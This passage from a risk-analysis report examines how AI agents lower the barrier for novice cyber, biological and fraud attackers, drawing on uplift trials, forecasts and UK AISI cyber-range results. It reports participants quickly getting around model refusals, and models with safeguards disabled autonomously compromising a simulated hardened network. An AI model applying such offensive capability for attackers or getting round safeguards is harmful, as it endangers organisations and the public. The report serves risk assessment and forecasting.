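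The sources also define success differently, since Anthropic's score can be high even if no attack succeeds. Findings on whether safeguards work differ too. Half of the RAND participants with AI met a refusal, but in the biology tests by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The models and topics differed, and participants may not count a refusal as much of a difficulty if they get around it quickly.

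Some disagreement would remain even after correcting for all this. None of these sources shows how often a novice using a current agent succeeds against a well-defended organisation, so people rely on their own expectations.

### A panel that researchers could repeat

Researchers could measure the decline better by repeating the same experiment every six months as the models change. Each time, they would recruit new novices with the same screening test and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would work without AI, and another would use the best publicly available agent at the time. The third would use the same open-weight model in every round, which is possible because the researchers can keep a copy that no company can update or withdraw.

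With the unchanging model, researchers could separate people's improvement at using AI from improvement in the AI itself, which trials tend to confuse. Suppose novices using that model succeed 20% of the time in the first round and 28% a year later, when other novices using the newest agent succeed 55% of the time. The eight-point rise would suggest that people have become better at using AI, and the 27-point gap between the two groups would suggest that the AI has improved. With 140 people in each group, the eight-point rise could easily be due to chance, so researchers would need several rounds to be sure of a trend.

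The tasks should stay mostly the same too. Researchers could keep them secret, replace about a quarter in each round and use the rest to put old and new results on one scale, as exam boards do. Some tasks should include defenders. Using the same automated defence in every round would keep the results comparable, and a second set of tasks with up-to-date defences would show whether defenders are keeping pace. Fraud tasks could use volunteers who have agreed to receive deceptive calls at some point during the study.

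Smaller groups of hobbyists and experts would help fit the rest of the skill curve. The researchers would record hours, costs and interventions for every participant, including those who failed. They would also run the agents alone on the same digital tasks to estimate how often people spoil an agent's right answer or correct a wrong one. They could then make a rough prediction for each new model before the next round.

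One round with three groups of 140 novices, 420 in total, would cost about $5.2 million at the biology trial's cost per participant. Computer tasks that take a day should be far cheaper than eight weeks in a laboratory, so the digital part could run every six months and the laboratory part less often. For periods when the evidence is urgent, Righetti suggests another option, a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as new models come out.

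The panel would share some weaknesses with existing trials. Fewer and fewer people will agree to work without AI, or remember how. Paskov and colleagues heard that the people researchers most want to study, such as criminals, are often impossible to recruit, and that volunteers have different motives and less time to practise. The panel could estimate how many people are able to carry out an attack, but not how many are willing. If AI companies and police used the panel's skill categories to describe the offenders they find, researchers could at least check whether people at the skill levels the panel finds newly capable are starting to appear in real cases.

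## How well can the decline be forecast?

Repeated trials would measure how far the barrier has fallen, but companies and governments also have to plan for models that don't exist yet. For that, they rely on expert judgement, trend lines and risk models. Expert judgement and trend lines now have short track records that can be checked.

### Seventy-seven predictions of one trial

Before anyone knew the results of the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all the core laboratory tasks. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

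| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Only 4 of the 77 trial participants with AI succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 1% to 13%. Bad luck therefore can't explain the gap between the median forecast and the result, and even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% looks too high.

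The forecasts of uplift were less clearly wrong. The superforecasters expected AI to roughly double novices' chances, and the trial was too small to rule that out. The forecasts of how often novices would succeed at all were further off. The virologists expected 30% of them to succeed without AI, more than four times the actual share, and only 40% with it. Perhaps their years of experience growing cells led them to underestimate how many things a beginner can get wrong.

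With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. But when the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest more than three-quarters of the time.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the results and each other's forecasts. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. This close agreement is little reason for confidence, because even if the true rate were exactly 7%, chance alone would put the result of a trial this size outside that range about four times in five.

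Nobody appears to have published such a repeat. UK AISI found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, so 7% may be too low, but the forecasters could equally be right that progress in the laboratory will be slow. Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. In this trial, however, people tended to overestimate what novices would do with the models.

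The survey also asked how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that would kill at least 100,000 or do $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the trial's results came out. The forecasters put the risk at 0.7% if a later trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. That fivefold increase would little more than double their initial estimate, which makes sense if much of the risk comes from accidents or from people who are already skilled.

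### The NCSC's forecasts

Britain's NCSC has published forecasts since early 2024, so some of the forecast periods have ended. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), it rated how much AI would help attackers of different skill levels over two years. It expected novices to get significant help with phishing and other deception, moderate help with malware, and none with moving between machines inside a victim's network.

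The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. In November 2026 the agency extended its outlook to 2028, and its headline forecasts were more about hostile states and critical infrastructure than about novices.

| Forecast | Made | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices gain most in phishing and deception | January 2024 | Workers in scam compounds used ChatGPT daily to write and translate | Came true |
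| Novices get no help moving through a network before 2026 | January 2024 | Few banned Claude users sought such help, but agents could do this work by spring 2026 | Roughly held, then quickly went out of date |
| Advanced uses depend on good training data | January 2024 | Attackers misused general commercial models | Did not happen |
| Skilled criminals sell AI tools that help novices | May 2025 | Some did, but anyone could also download ARTEX free | Came true, partly by another route |
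| Fully automated, advanced attacks are unlikely before 2027 ends | May 2025 | Models managed it in a simulation | Ability came early, no clear real case |
| Attackers are likely to use AI against old flaws at scale by 2028 | Mid-2026 | Widespread attacks on known weaknesses in autumn 2026 | Apparently came early |
| AI-powered malware is highly likely in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 | November 2026 | Too soon to tell | Open |

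The mid-2026 forecast comes from RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, which reports remarks by the NCSC's chief executive. In the table, the May 2025 forecast's "to 2027" is taken to include 2027.

The NCSC uses a standard British government scale, on which "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35% and "highly likely" means 80% to 90%. Events it calls unlikely should happen about three times in ten, so one such event doesn't prove its judgement is poor. Assessing its judgement fairly would require dozens of forecasts with clear outcomes.

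It is hard to tell whether forecasts of this decline have come true. In the JadePuffer ransomware attack, an agent did the technical work, but a person chose the victim and set up the servers, and the attack may not have counted as "advanced". The May 2025 forecast would be easier to judge if it specified a type of victim, a standard of security and how much a person could do in an attack that still counted as fully automated.

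The 2024 assessment also contains two different forecasts about malware. Its table lists a moderate gain for novices, but according to its text, any help in this area is likely to go to people who are already capable. Someone could later cite either forecast as correct. By August 2025 a person with little programming skill was selling ransomware written with Claude, yet Cisco Talos found that unskilled people's AI-written programs usually did little.

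The NCSC's more instructive mistake was to think that attackers would need large collections of malicious code to get the most from AI, which would have favoured states. But the Chinese state-backed group of 2025 used Claude Code, a commercial product. General models that can hack spread faster than private training data, because they reach millions of customers on the day of release unless the company restricts them. The NCSC had warned that its 2024 assessment assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and in 2025 it added that "technical surprise is likely". That warning was right, but readers couldn't tell from it which part of the forecast to distrust.

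By November 2026, some of what had been forecast was already happening. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC saw a "real prospect" of such a rise, although experts had not yet observed an increase in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The warning therefore partly described a rise that had already begun.

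It is still unclear whether the total will become unprecedented. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) gives a possible baseline of 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which the NCSC rated 80 as nationally significant. A much higher count next year would confirm the forecast but would not show how many of the attackers were beginners.

### Extending a trend line

The usual way to forecast AI's abilities is to measure several generations of models and assume that progress continues at the same rate. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

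*L* = *L*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *L*₀ is the length today. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, with 80% reliability. The table extends that figure at three doubling times. The longest and shortest are the institute's estimates from November 2025 and February 2026. The middle one is an estimate by Lyptus Research for the period since 2024, which used a 50% success rate and comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

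| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 5.7 months | 69 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| 4.7 months | 94 minutes | 9.2 hours |

Modest differences in the estimated doubling time produce forecasts that differ fourfold within two years. All three rates were too slow. Starting from Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, even the fastest rate would put the best models of April 2026 at a task length of around 40 minutes. But the institute found that two models from that month, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, almost always completed tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours.

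This comparison is rough because the institute fitted its trend to several models, so the line need not pass exactly through Sonnet 4.5. The institute also had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and those may have suited AI unusually well. But those problems alone are unlikely to explain a miss this large.

The earlier data gave little warning. Leaving out any one of the older models would have moved the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check shows that no single model determined the trend, but not whether the trend will last. The institute said explicitly that its curve was not a prediction.

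The test suite was also becoming too easy for the newest models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the institute could estimate the length of tasks these models could complete only by limiting them to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, the models succeeded too often for the institute to calculate an estimate. METR has had a similar problem when testing skills used in AI research, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes as increasingly hard to measure.

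### The hacking range solved in December 2026

To test models on more than short tasks, UK AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the hardest of these, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has strong security controls and no planted way in. The models had network access but no login details, and had to find their own route to administrative control of the research department's systems.

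GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 74%.

The institute had spent five months building the range, and models solved it the first time it was used. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute. All three models came out between July and November 2026, so the success rate rose from zero to nearly 100% within about four months.

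A pass-or-fail test gives little warning of such a jump. Counting completed steps would help, and so would using a mix of easier and harder ranges, because at least one would then be more likely to be neither impossible nor trivial for current models.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company, for reasons Zorz (2026) lists in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Automatic protection software was running, but no security team was watching. The institute had switched off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and a network fault gave the models more access than the institute intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

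Other choices put the models at a disadvantage. Zorz notes that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the results. A novice's guidance might add little, though, because the people most able to steer an agent through a difficult attack are experts.

### What separates the range from a novice's attack

The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which the public can't normally do. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable abilities during 2027. In its July analysis, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months found in earlier internal tests. If that holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, between March and June 2027.

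Packaging the model for unskilled users could be quick, since the agents in the range received only an objective. If packaging takes up to three months, a novice could have a usable version between March and September 2027. This forecast covers only when the tool will be available. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and a novice could still choose a hopeless target or misunderstand what the agent has found.

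Much of what happens next will depend on defenders. The NCSC told Martin's readers to expect defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own the systems and can monitor and change them. Britain has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. It also plans a £70 million centre to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

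These defences won't protect everyone equally. In May 2025, the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, and predicted a divide between organisations that keep up and a large number that don't. By late 2027, a novice with an agent might often break into neglected networks but still have almost no chance against a bank, so the two need separate forecasts rather than a single one for "companies".

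Motive is harder to predict than any of this. A bored teenager could afford a $168 attack, but an attacker earns nothing from controlling a research company's computers until someone sells the data or extorts a payment. Tests of models can't measure how many people will want to do that.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Quantitative risk models are meant to connect these separate estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes SaferAI's general approach, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this kind of modelling to nine cyberattacks. Researchers start with indicators of what AI can do, such as benchmark scores, and experts estimate how each indicator affects the factors in the model, such as the number of attackers. This design is good for estimating how likely a whole attack is to succeed, but it can't be used to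 estimate some relationships between the steps, such as how likely an attacker who succeeds at one step is to succeed at another.

The difficult part of the forecast is converting a benchmark score into a real attacker's chance of success. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes one attempt with 18 experts, two of whom left after an hour. The experts considered a cybercrime group that had a 25% chance of developing and deploying malware successfully without AI, and estimated how that chance would change if the group had a model that could solve increasingly difficult test problems. On average, they thought the models of the time might raise the chance by 5% to 10%.

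That exercise made the experts' assumptions visible, which is valuable even if the assumptions are wrong. But the biology survey is a reason to be careful with such numbers. The virologists' estimate of novices' unaided success was more than four times too high, and a risk model that multiplied by it would overstate the final figure by the same factor, even if the rest of the calculation were correct.

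An invented example shows how uncertainty builds up. Suppose 100 unskilled attackers each make 10 attempts a year and succeed 2% of the time. Suppose forecasters think agents will either leave the number of attackers unchanged or triple it, and will multiply attempts by two to ten. They are unsure whether the success rate will rise, because defences may improve and newcomers may be less capable.

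| | Before agents | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Success per attempt | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| Successful attacks a year | 20 | 20 | 1,800 |

No single row looks absurdly uncertain, but together they give a result anywhere from no change to a 90-fold increase. Reaching either extreme would require all three estimates to be at the low end or all three at the high end, which would be surprising. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and the uncertainties follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for successful attacks narrows to about 50 to 710, with a central estimate of 190.

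The errors may not be independent. If news of easy successes attracts more attackers, high values will tend to occur together and the range will widen again. If a flood of attempts makes victims more careful, the range will narrow.

Even if a perfect trial showed that the success rate in this example was exactly 2.4%, the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the forecast would still run from about 70 to 500 attacks. The trial wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how many people want to attack or how often they will try. For a crime whose success rate is already well known, counting would-be offenders may be more useful than another trial.

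### Errors in both directions

Experts expected too much of novices with AI in the biology trial, and the results of the 2025 cyber trial were outdated within months. The comparison isn't exact, because no one surveyed forecasters before the cyber trial, and RAND's researchers measured what chatbots could do at the time without claiming the results would last. But anyone who used either the virologists' expectations or RAND's completion rates to predict 2026 could have been badly wrong.

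Both errors involve the person using the AI. Forecasters seem to have assumed that novices could apply much of the models' knowledge in the laboratory. The cyber trial measured people who had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves, which agents soon made unnecessary. For digital attacks on unmonitored systems, tests of the model alone are now probably a better starting point than old trials of chatbot users. Laboratory forecasts should still start from what novices achieve in practice, at least until robots that do the work become cheap.

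Forecasts also need to be reviewed early. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC now considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. An annual review might be enough for laboratory skills if the forecasters are right that reaching 11% will be slow. It would have been far too slow for cyberattacks in 2026, when two models always passed a test that another model had always failed.

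Forecasters have much less data on fraud and disinformation. The NCSC's 2025 assessment excluded influence operations, and UK AISI's cyber tasks don't involve winning a stranger's trust over several weeks. A forecaster could use the falling price of AI to estimate when it will become cheaper than the workers in scam compounds, but they would have to guess how many victims will keep talking to it and whether the gangs will have enough ways to move the extra money.
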